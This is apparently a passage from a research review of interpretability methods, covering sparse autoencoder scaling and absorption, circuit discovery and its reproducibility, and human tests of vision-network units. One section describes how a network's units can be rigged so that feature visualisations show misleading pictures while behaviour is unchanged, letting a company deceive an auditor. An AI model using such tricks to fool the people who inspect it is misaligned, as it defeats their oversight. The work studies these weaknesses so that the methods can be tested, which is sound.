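An SAE's reconstruction improves with scale, and researchers can predict its loss quite well from the total number of latents and the number active at once. Improvement with scale is evidence for the method only if the SAE also recovers more features. In Plascencia's main experiment, doubling the number of latents from 256 to 512 raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%.

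Some of the remaining error may persist whatever dictionary is used. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *Sparse but Wrong* cites earlier findings that SAE errors may be partly nonlinear, and that language models represent some concepts as circles rather than straight directions. Adding more directions captures such structure poorly, so a researcher would expect the error to level off above zero as the dictionary grows. That would be evidence against the assumption of straight directions rather than against the training.

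Absorption might even get worse with scale, since a larger dictionary has more room for specialised latents. According to Bal, earlier work on language models found that changing the SAE's size or sparsity does not resolve it. But in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) predict that if a general feature such as "animal" disappears as an SAE grows, it should come back once the SAE is large enough. Assuming that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of basic features, they prove that larger SAEs recover more of these features, starting with the most common.

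They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,000-latent SAEs had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features, while principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, found no shared directions in most comparisons. The most relevant test measured how well the SAEs recovered known hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. One of the two largest sizes recovered each level best, though some general features disappeared at middle sizes and then returned.

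This is the best evidence that scale can fix some of the failures, and it doesn't necessarily conflict with the calculation for A and B. The theory limits the number of active latents to match the data but doesn't penalise their total size, so using two latents for a dog adds no penalty. The theorem also assumes that training gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss, which is hard to check on a real model. A feature that persists across sizes may still not be basic. Other researchers trained a second SAE on the latent directions of a first one and found that a latent for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

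### Changing the objective

A Matryoshka SAE is a direct attempt to remove the incentive for absorption. The designer chooses several sizes, such as the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and the whole dictionary, and requires each group to reconstruct the activation without the latents that come after it:

L = Σₘ ‖h − (D₁…ₘ z₁…ₘ + c)‖² + sparsity penalty, summed over the chosen sizes m

If the small inner dictionary has a latent for "animal" but none for "dog", leaving the "animal" latent off when the text is about a dog would increase the inner dictionary's reconstruction error.

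The effect is easy to calculate for A and B when the inner dictionary has one latent and the full dictionary has two. The table leaves out the sparsity penalty.

| First latent | Inner error | Full error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, active whenever A is present | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| A, but silent when B is present (absorption) | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Tilted about 9° from A towards B | 0.076 | 0.008 | 0.084 |

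Absorption now has twice the loss of the true dictionary, so the redesign works as intended. But a tilted latent has a lower loss than either, for the same reason as in the SAEs with too few active latents. The inner dictionary has no separate latent for B, so its one latent partly represents B as well as A. At a tilt of 9°, the latent's cosine similarity with A is still 0.99, high enough to pass any of the recovery tests above. If B accompanied A half the time, the best tilt would be 22.5°, and the similarity of 0.92 would fail Plascencia's criterion of 0.95.

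Plascencia recounts that the Matryoshka SAE team planted a tree of features and showed that standard SAEs absorbed the general ones, while the nested design reduced the problem. But when Korznikov and colleagues ran four SAE designs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka had the lowest similarity to the true features, even though that dataset contains many hierarchies.

The network itself limits what other redesigns can achieve. Cui et al. traced the gap between the SAE's loss and the error in reconstructing the true features to the overlap between the network's own feature directions. Reweighting the loss narrows the gap, but the SAE can't change the overlap. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, made a related argument about dead latents, which never activate. When directions overlap heavily, a tiny change in the input can greatly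 change the ideal sparse code, and a one-pass encoder can't reproduce that change. Their SAE weakens the L1 penalty on latents that are often active, strengthens it on the others, and adds a penalty on squared activations to make the ideal code more stable.

On artificial data with little overlap, all the designs Chaudhry and colleagues compared worked reasonably well. With heavy overlap, TopK lost more than 95% of its latents at typical settings and the new version lost about 41%, which is clearly better but far from solving the problem. The comparison put TopK at a disadvantage, because they trained every SAE without the extra loss terms that researchers normally use to revive dead latents.

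### Benchmark noise

On a real language model, researchers can't compare an SAE's loss with that of a true dictionary, so they judge a redesign by its benchmark scores. Chanin's audit of SAEBench measured how much these scores vary by running each benchmark five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. If the five scores have standard deviation s, two single scores have to differ by about 3.93s to be reliably different at the 95% level.

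| Benchmark | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL (causal editing) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

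A rise in the last score from 0.09 to 0.15 could easily be noise, even though it would look like a big improvement for a new design. The last two benchmarks have a worse problem when they remove 500 latents at a time, because their scores fall during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

Training also adds noise. Chanin took four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed only in the number of nested levels and trained each one three times. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measure only reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL and two versions of sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets, compared with five in the original probing benchmark. On several of the other 27 metrics, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds of training, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have picked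 one more or less at random.

The metrics also ranked SAEs differently. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44 for four SAEs that Chanin had deliberately made very different, but only 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. Most proposed improvements to SAEs are small changes, like the differences between those variants. So whether scores rise slightly or stay flat over a run of papers is poor evidence of whether SAEs are getting closer to a model's real features.

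## Repeated runs and rival explanations in circuit discovery

Chanin found noise in SAE benchmarks by rerunning them. Repeated runs are harder to interpret in circuit discovery, because two runs can produce different circuits that both pass the researcher's test. Either the search went wrong at least once, or the behaviour has more than one valid description, and a researcher who confuses these explanations may try to fix the wrong thing.

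### From a behaviour to a circuit

The best-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues worked out a circuit for this by hand and published it in 2023. This kind of search has five steps.

1. Choose a behaviour and a score. Here the score is the network's logit (its raw score for a possible next word) for "Mary" minus its logit for "John".
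2. Pair each prompt with a corrupted one that lacks the crucial information, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".
3. Run the network on the original prompt, but replace the activation of one component with its value from the corrupted prompt, or with an average over many corrupted prompts. Researchers call this an ablation.
4. Keep the components whose ablation changes the score substantially.
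5. Ablate everything outside the circuit at once, and calculate how much of the score survives:

faithfulness = [F(Mary) − F(John)] / [M(Mary) − M(John)] × 100%

M is the full network's logits, and F is the logits after the ablation. Wang and colleagues' circuit reached 87%. It consists of attention heads, which move information between words. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and the last ones copy the remaining name.

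Conmy and colleagues automated steps 3 and 4 in 2023 with a program called ACDC. It works backwards from the output, ablating one connection at a time and permanently removing it if the output barely changes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections by the counting rule in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026). That gives 2^32,491 possible circuits, a number with 9,781 digits, so no program can try them all.

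When a network has redundant components, removing them one at a time can produce different circuits depending on the order. Suppose any one of three heads is enough to produce "Mary". ACDC removes the first two heads it tests, because the network can still produce "Mary" without them, and keeps the last. Two runs that end on different heads give circuits with no heads in common, yet each circuit is faithful and has nothing left to remove. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that ACDC's output depends on the order of testing, as well as on the threshold and the score. Real networks also have backup heads, which contribute more when a researcher ablates the important ones.

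### A score that depends on the ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. Some researchers replaced a component's whole output, while others replaced only what it sends to one other component. The studies also differed in the replacement values and in which words of the prompt they altered. When Miller and colleagues varied these choices for the indirect-object circuit, some versions gave a faithfulness below 0%, meaning that the circuit scored "John" above "Mary", and others gave more than 100%. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis had a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit scored "Mary" further above "John" than the full network did.

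Even the order of averaging and dividing affects a circuit's faithfulness score. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 89%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave lower figures than dividing first. Faithfulness also varied widely from prompt to prompt, so a circuit that matched the network on average often failed to match it on individual prompts.

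Some of this variation comes from an incompletely specified task rather than a bad circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so the researcher knows the correct circuit. One such network calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the activation on that connection with its value from another input changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros breaks the program. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only if working out positions is part of the task.

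Earlier tests of ACDC and two other search methods had used ablations of the first kind but scored the results against the circuits that are correct for zero ablation, so the searches appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues made the two ablations match, all three methods recovered the correct circuits perfectly in both Tracr networks studied, which showed that the errors came from the test. For GPT-2, "the circuit for indirect objects" is too vague a description to check. A researcher has to specify, for example, whether it includes the components that make the model output a name at all.

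### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full network should have nearly equal chances of getting the higher score (within 10 percentage points of one half).
- Independence: after the researcher ablates the circuit, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full network's scores.
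- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, the team added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

They applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and four that researchers had found in trained networks.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
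| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is very demanding because it counts how often the circuit outscores the full network and ignores the margins. A circuit that always scored slightly below the full network would fail. Passing isn't conclusive either. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the data show no significant departure, and the team did not measure how often the tests miss a real one.

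The minimality failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. Yet both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections. The searches had clearly found something, but it was larger and less self-contained than the word "circuit" suggests. The induction and docstring circuits did better, but they came from toy transformers, so these results give little reason to expect cleaner circuits in larger networks.

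### Rival circuits and the cost of searching

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts how researchers found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour in toy networks small enough to search exhaustively, even when the weights were random. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists several forms of this ambiguity: more than one circuit with zero error, more than one interpretation of a circuit, and more than one algorithm that matches the network's causal structure.

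*Explanation Multiplicity* examined how circuits vary when researchers make different but defensible choices, such as the search objective, ablation, corrupted prompts and threshold. At a fixed size, the circuits had an instability of 0.2746, compared with 0.4230 for random circuits (lower is more stable), so they do carry information about the network. But they were functionally uncorrelated, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.0146, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is evidence against the rival circuits being one mechanism under different descriptions. The paper does not attribute the problem to random seeds, so rerunning the same search with a new seed would tend to underestimate it.

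Better search programs can give only limited help. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of every transformer. They proved that finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on even one input is NP-complete. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm that solves every case of such a problem, and most computer scientists think none exists. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size. It gets harder if the circuit must work on every possible input.

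An easier task is to find a working circuit along with one component whose removal breaks it. The other components may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal, prove that an efficient algorithm can find one for a given input, and argue that ACDC suits this task well. That would explain why ACDC's circuits are often useful but rarely minimal.

These theorems concern the hardest possible networks. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easy, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. Programs that solve other NP-complete problems well in practice might also help with the single-input version. So, barring a revolution in complexity theory, circuit discovery is doomed only if the goal is to efficiently find the smallest circuit in every network, which few users need.

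### Sparse autoencoders from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each latent in one SAE to a latent in the other and counted the pair as shared if their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The share of latents that met this test was 42% for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000.

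Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activations well. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable features that another would find. Longer training increased the overlap between SAEs, but larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the network's true features.

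In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and compared their decoder directions to study the latents that fail to reappear. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing these unstable latents affected reconstruction and the network's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many because they are active less often. With longer training, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

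To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe the points in a plane, so the runs recovered the same plane but different directions within it. The experimenters knew what those 20 features were, but the data were not enough to identify them.

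The team suggests that GPT-2's unstable latents have a similar cause, since latents from different runs occupy much the same region. The evidence is weaker here because that region's effective dimension is about 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Two sets of directions that each fill more than half of the space will overlap substantially, whatever they represent.

Stability passed a control that automated interpretation failed. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, while many labels still scored well. But a stable latent can still be wrong, as an absorbed "dog" latent would be. In this study, SAEs with an L1 penalty were almost perfectly stable but explained less of the variance than TopK SAEs with about as many active latents.

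### Telling errors from alternatives

Whether two circuits contradict each other depends on what the researcher claims about them. In the example of the three spare heads, "head 1 is enough" and "head 2 is enough" are both true. "The network needs head 1" is false, which the researcher can show by ablating head 1 in the intact network and still getting "Mary".

If two explanations conflict, they should predict different results for some experiment. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine Spanish word "el". In the data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so the neuron might detect men or doctors. More sentences of the same kind won't show which, but one about a male nurse would. When no experiment relevant to the claim separates two explanations, a researcher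 can use either one, but shouldn't call it the network's true mechanism.

If a steadier estimate reduces disagreement between runs, at least some of that disagreement was error. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts each from a pool of about 10,000 and used each to search for a circuit. Circuits found by a new search method, CEAP, overlapped more than those found by EAP-IG, a standard method, and were about as faithful, so some of the disagreement under EAP-IG came from the search. However, the network used distinct circuits for prompts with different sentence templates. Pooling those prompts would blend two mechanisms into one, and a better search would not fix that.

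Disagreement may also disappear after a change of coordinates. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) applied SAEs trained on one copy of Pythia-70M to other copies trained from different seeds. The SAEs reconstructed the other copies' activations worse than a constant guess would. With a single rotation fitted on one batch of activations, they did almost as well as on the copy they were trained on. The SAEs had seemed not to transfer because the networks used different axes.

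Agreement between runs on a summary of the circuit is weaker evidence than agreement on the circuit itself. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found circuits in Gemma-2-2B from two random draws of examples, then used them to make the model less sycophantic. The circuits shared only 58% of their connections, but the resulting steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. The paper explains that each vector averages many directions, so it hardly depends on which connections the search picked. Either circuit is therefore good enough for steering, but the similarity of the vectors doesn't establish that either is the mechanism of sycophancy.

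### Repairing the search

Many search programs save time by estimating the effect of an ablation from a gradient instead of performing the ablation. McCann compared the estimates with measured effects for the six blocks of a Pythia-70M network and found a correlation of only 0.05. Integrated gradients raised it to 0.98. The high correlation is almost guaranteed mathematically, since the method's scores add up to the true effect, but it does show that more computation can fix this fault.

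*Certified Circuits* (2026) makes the search more consistent by basing each decision on 1,000 random deletions. Across 40 seeds and 100 ImageNet classes, the circuits overlapped by 97.3% on average. The method therefore removes most of the variation caused by its own random draws. High overlap doesn't prove that the circuit is correct, because a search can make the same mistake every time.

Networks with built-in circuits can reveal such consistent mistakes. Failure on one is strong evidence against a search, but success is weaker evidence in its favor, since a compiled program is much tidier than a trained network. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, therefore includes ordinary language models as well as a network with a known circuit, and scores every search on the same tasks. Gradient-based attribution and methods that learn which connections to mask did best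 at finding circuits. Using common tasks makes it easier to choose between searches, but two quite different circuits can still get the same faithfulness score.

### Weakening the claim or changing the network

A researcher can also make a less detailed claim. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched for circuits in ESM-3, a model trained on proteins, with five seeds. Of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any circuit, 149 appeared in at least four of the five. Of the 9,461 neurons that appeared in any circuit, only 3,394 did. A claim about which heads matter is therefore much safer here than a claim about which neurons matter.

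Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, weaken the claim in a different way, since each graph describes how the network handles a single prompt, not a general behaviour. They also change the network under study. Researchers train a replacement for some of its layers, built from sparse latents like those of an SAE, and then trace how the active latents affect one another. Anthropic reported that its largest replacement for a small language model predicted the same next word as the original about half the time, and that the graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. With coverage that low, a graph is best treated as a source of hypotheses to test on the original network. The replacement is also a trained dictionary, so it may well have the same seed problem as SAEs.

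OpenAI researchers took the opposite approach in 2025 and trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each component connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with a similar training loss. Training sparse networks does not untangle the circuits in existing models. It also makes the networks less capable, and the researchers had not found a way to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. But the comparison can help researchers diagnose a failed circuit search. If similar pruning finds small circuits in a sparse network and sprawling ones in an ordinary network, the search method is probably not the only problem. Ordinary networks may not do these tasks with small, separate parts.

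## Human and ablation experiments on vision networks

Before researchers searched for circuits in language models, many tried to explain image networks one unit at a time. In a convolutional network, a unit usually means a channel, which is one filter that the network applies at every position in the image. Researchers hoped that each unit detected one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's head, and that a catalogue of units would together explain the network. They have since tested this idea in several ways, and most have moved on to a modified version of it.

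### Finding out what a unit detects

Feature visualisation climbs from random noise towards the image that activates a unit most. At each step, the program changes the image x in the direction that increases the unit's activation a(x) fastest:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here η is the step size. On its own, this procedure tends to produce noisy patterns that mean nothing to a person. Researchers therefore shift and rotate the image between steps, or penalise images that look unnatural. These additions make the pictures easier to read, but also make them depend partly on what the researchers think an image should look like.

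Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, worked from labels instead. They assembled a collection of images in which people had marked the regions that show each of 1,197 concepts, including objects, textures and colours. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and compared the regions above the threshold with the regions marked for each concept:

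overlap = area in both regions / area in either region, summed over the images

They called a unit a detector of its best-matching concept if the overlap was above 0.04. This threshold is stricter than it looks, since a unit that marks 0.5% of all positions can score at most 0.05 on a concept that covers 10% of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable units, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones.

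Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that last layer, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the old ones. The network's outputs stay exactly the same if its next step undoes the rotation, yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This was good evidence for studying units rather than arbitrary mixtures of them. But the comparison was only with random directions, and a deliberate search might still find directions that are better than the units.

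### Removing selective units

If a unit that responds mainly to cats is how the network recognises cats, removing it should do more damage than removing a unit with no clear preference. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. They then fixed one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's loss rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the damage (a correlation of 0.095). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, selective units mattered *less* (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers.

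Overall accuracy can hide the damage from ablation, though. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but found large losses on a few classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found some units that matter for most classes, some that matter for a few, and some that don't seem to matter at all. Redundancy can also hide a unit's importance, as it does for components in circuit discovery.

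Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, got around this by changing the training instead of the finished network. They added average selectivity to the loss, with a weight α that could reward or penalise it:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

With a negative α, they cut selectivity in a CIFAR-10 network by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with an accuracy loss of about 2%. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried. They also checked that the selectivity had not moved from single units to mixtures of units.

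These results rule out the claim that a network needs class-selective units to classify well. Ordinary networks may still use such units, since a network trained to avoid them may find another way to classify. Class selectivity is also different from feature detection. A wheel detector responds to cars, buses and bicycles, so it would score modestly on the selectivity index even though it is easy to interpret. Morcos and colleagues had pointed out that they measured only selectivity for classes.

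Researchers had rarely said what evidence would count against the importance of single units. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that striking pictures had given the field a false sense of understanding, and they showed how to make a vague claim testable. Their example was "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function", which makes no specific prediction. Their stronger version predicts that removing units selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the units are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on patterns spread across units. If so, removing a curve *direction*, a weighted combination of many units, should reduce accuracy more than removing single units.

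### Asking people to predict a unit's response

Leavitt and Morcos also asked for controlled experiments with people. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran one in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They used Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet, the network on which researchers had developed most feature visualisations. Participants saw up to nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it very weakly, then had to choose which of two new photos activates the unit strongly. The reference images were either synthetic or, as a simple baseline, ordinary photos from the dataset.

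With synthetic references, the ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With photos they were right 92% of the time, and were faster and more confident. When people saw only one strongly activating image, they were right 65% of the time with synthetic images and 73% with photos. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay people. Participants did not do significantly better on units that looked especially interpretable than on random ones, so the result isn't due to an unlucky choice of units.

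*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) describes a harder task, predicting how a unit's activation changes when part of a photo is covered. Accuracy was 60% with no visualisation and 68% with synthetic images, which had no substantial advantage over simpler alternatives. Feature visualisation therefore provides some information about a unit, but photos that take almost no effort to find provide at least as much.

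One possible defence was that the networks were too small. A larger network has more units, so each unit might not have to serve several purposes. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the two-photo task on nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of the responses passed the quality checks.

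None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. With photos as references, scores were around 80% for all nine networks, and synthetic images were less helpful for every one. Researchers had expected that training a network to resist adversarial images would produce clearer visualisations. This training did make the synthetic images more helpful, but still less helpful than photos. The largest of these networks is tiny by current standards, so the study can't rule out that much greater scale would help. But if scale helped, a 13-fold increase in size and a 400-fold increase in data should have produced some sign of it.

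The scores of 80% also came from the easiest version of the task, where the two new photos were those that activate the unit most and least in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two networks with less extreme photos. Even at the 99th percentile of activation, scores fell steeply with photos as references and were little better than chance with synthetic images, so people had learned to recognise a unit's extremes but not how it usually behaves.

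### Flaws in the prediction task

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can score above chance on this task without understanding the unit. They replaced the strongly activating references with photos from the middle of the unit's range, which contain almost no information about what it detects. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, presumably by ruling out the photo that looked more like the weakly activating references.

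The new baselines affect comparisons between networks. The 2023 study scored ResNet-50 slightly higher than ViT-B/32, at 83% against 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves about 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 27 for ViT-B/32, and conclude that the order reverses. But the reversal depends on how the scores are corrected. As a share of the possible improvement over the baseline, the two networks are almost equal, at 57.5% and 56.9%. It is safer to conclude that the task can't rank networks this close together, and that the reversal doesn't support the idea that scale helps.

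A high score on a well-controlled prediction test shows that an explanation contains information people can use on the kind of input tested, but not that the network uses the unit. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly notes that images that strongly activate a feature can look coherent even if the feature has no influence on the output. Only an intervention, such as ablation, can test for that influence. A low score is harder to interpret, because the unit may respond to several unrelated things, the reference images may be poor, or the unit may detect something real that people have no concept for.

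### Why a better picture would not be enough

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualisation can be unrelated to what a unit does on photos. They built a unit A that behaves like a feather detector F on photos, but whose visualisation shows what a doughnut detector D responds to. It needs a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photo and 0 for a synthetic image:

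B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

If k is very large, a photo sets B to zero, so A equals F, and a synthetic image sets C to zero, so A equals D. The classifier can easily distinguish the two because a visualisation looks artificial at every step from noise to finished picture. When the team manipulated every unit in the last layer of Inception V1 this way, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture without changing accuracy. A company could therefore deceive an auditor who relied on feature visualisations.

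Few networks contain deliberate tricks, so they also ran a check on an unmodified Inception V1. They used last-layer units because each is known to stand for one class. A good visualisation of "cat" should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photos of cats do. For about the first two thirds of the network, the activations it produced were no more similar to those from cat photos than the activations from photos of other classes were. Some difference is acceptable in the earliest layers, which respond to colour and texture, but it is harder to excuse in the middle layers, which are supposed to detect parts of objects.

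The underlying problem is that a function's maximum reveals little about the rest of it. Suppose two units each take a single input t between 0 and 1, and their activations rise steadily from 0 to 1. The first reaches 0.9 by t = 0.1 and then rises slowly to 1. The second is still at 0.1 when t = 0.9 and then rises quickly to 1. Their strongest and weakest inputs are identical, but at t = 0.5 the first unit's activation is about 0.94 and the second's is about 0.06. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity remains for neural networks in general, and even for functions known to be convex. Without further knowledge, no way of reading the visualisation is guaranteed to predict activation better than guessing the midpoint between the minimum and the maximum.

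This theorem is about the worst case, so visualisations may still be informative about typical units, and Borowski and colleagues' participants did better than chance with them. But the theorem fits the human results well. People could use synthetic images to recognise inputs near the extremes, but lost almost all of that ability with slightly less extreme inputs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them. A better optimiser would not make it suitable for confirming them, because even the exact maximum doesn't show how the unit responds to other inputs.

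### From units to directions

Zimmermann and colleagues stated the assumption behind all these studies, that a network represents each feature with a single unit. Polysemantic units break this assumption. A picture of what most activates such a unit may show a mixture of its features, or only one.

Researchers responded by trying to explain directions that combine many units, instead of single units. Let h(x) be the list of all unit activations in a layer. The activation along a direction v is v · h(x), and a single unit is the special case in which v has only one non-zero entry. SAEs supply the directions. Researchers still aimed to find recognisable features and kept most of their tools, since a program can search for images that maximise v · h(x) as easily as for images that maximise one unit's activation.

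The rotation experiment doesn't contradict this move, because it showed only that random directions match fewer concepts than units do, and an SAE's directions are not random. Units may be partly aligned with features, which would explain both why they matched more concepts than random directions and why people could predict them only at the extremes. The human studies alone could not establish this, because they don't distinguish a unit with several meanings from a poor explanation of a unit with one. So there is much stronger evidence that some units lack a single meaning than that all of them do.

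### Dictionaries for vision models

By 2025, researchers were training SAEs on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires explanations to be understandable, to be testable by controlled experiments, and to allow precise intervention. These requirements are close to what Leavitt and Morcos had asked for. Lee and colleagues agree that causal methods come closer to that standard than pictures did, but argue that many still fall short because changing one feature often affects several behaviours or works only on some inputs.

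Colin and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understood SAE latents in six vision transformers, using tasks with no answer options to eliminate. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photos and maps of where the latent was active. Some then clicked where they expected the latent to activate in a new photo, and others described it in words. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people. In the table, a clicking score of 50 is chance, agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were, and confidence is on a five-point scale.

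| Model | Clicking | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are general-purpose models, and all did worse than ViT-B, which is the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2, the model on which they clicked least accurately and agreed least, so confidence is a poor substitute for a test of understanding. Models whose latents were active in small, compact regions scored higher on every measure. Performance on standard vision tasks did not predict the scores, but with six models the study could have detected only a very strong relationship. The study didn't compare latents with units, so it doesn't show how much switching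 to directions helped.

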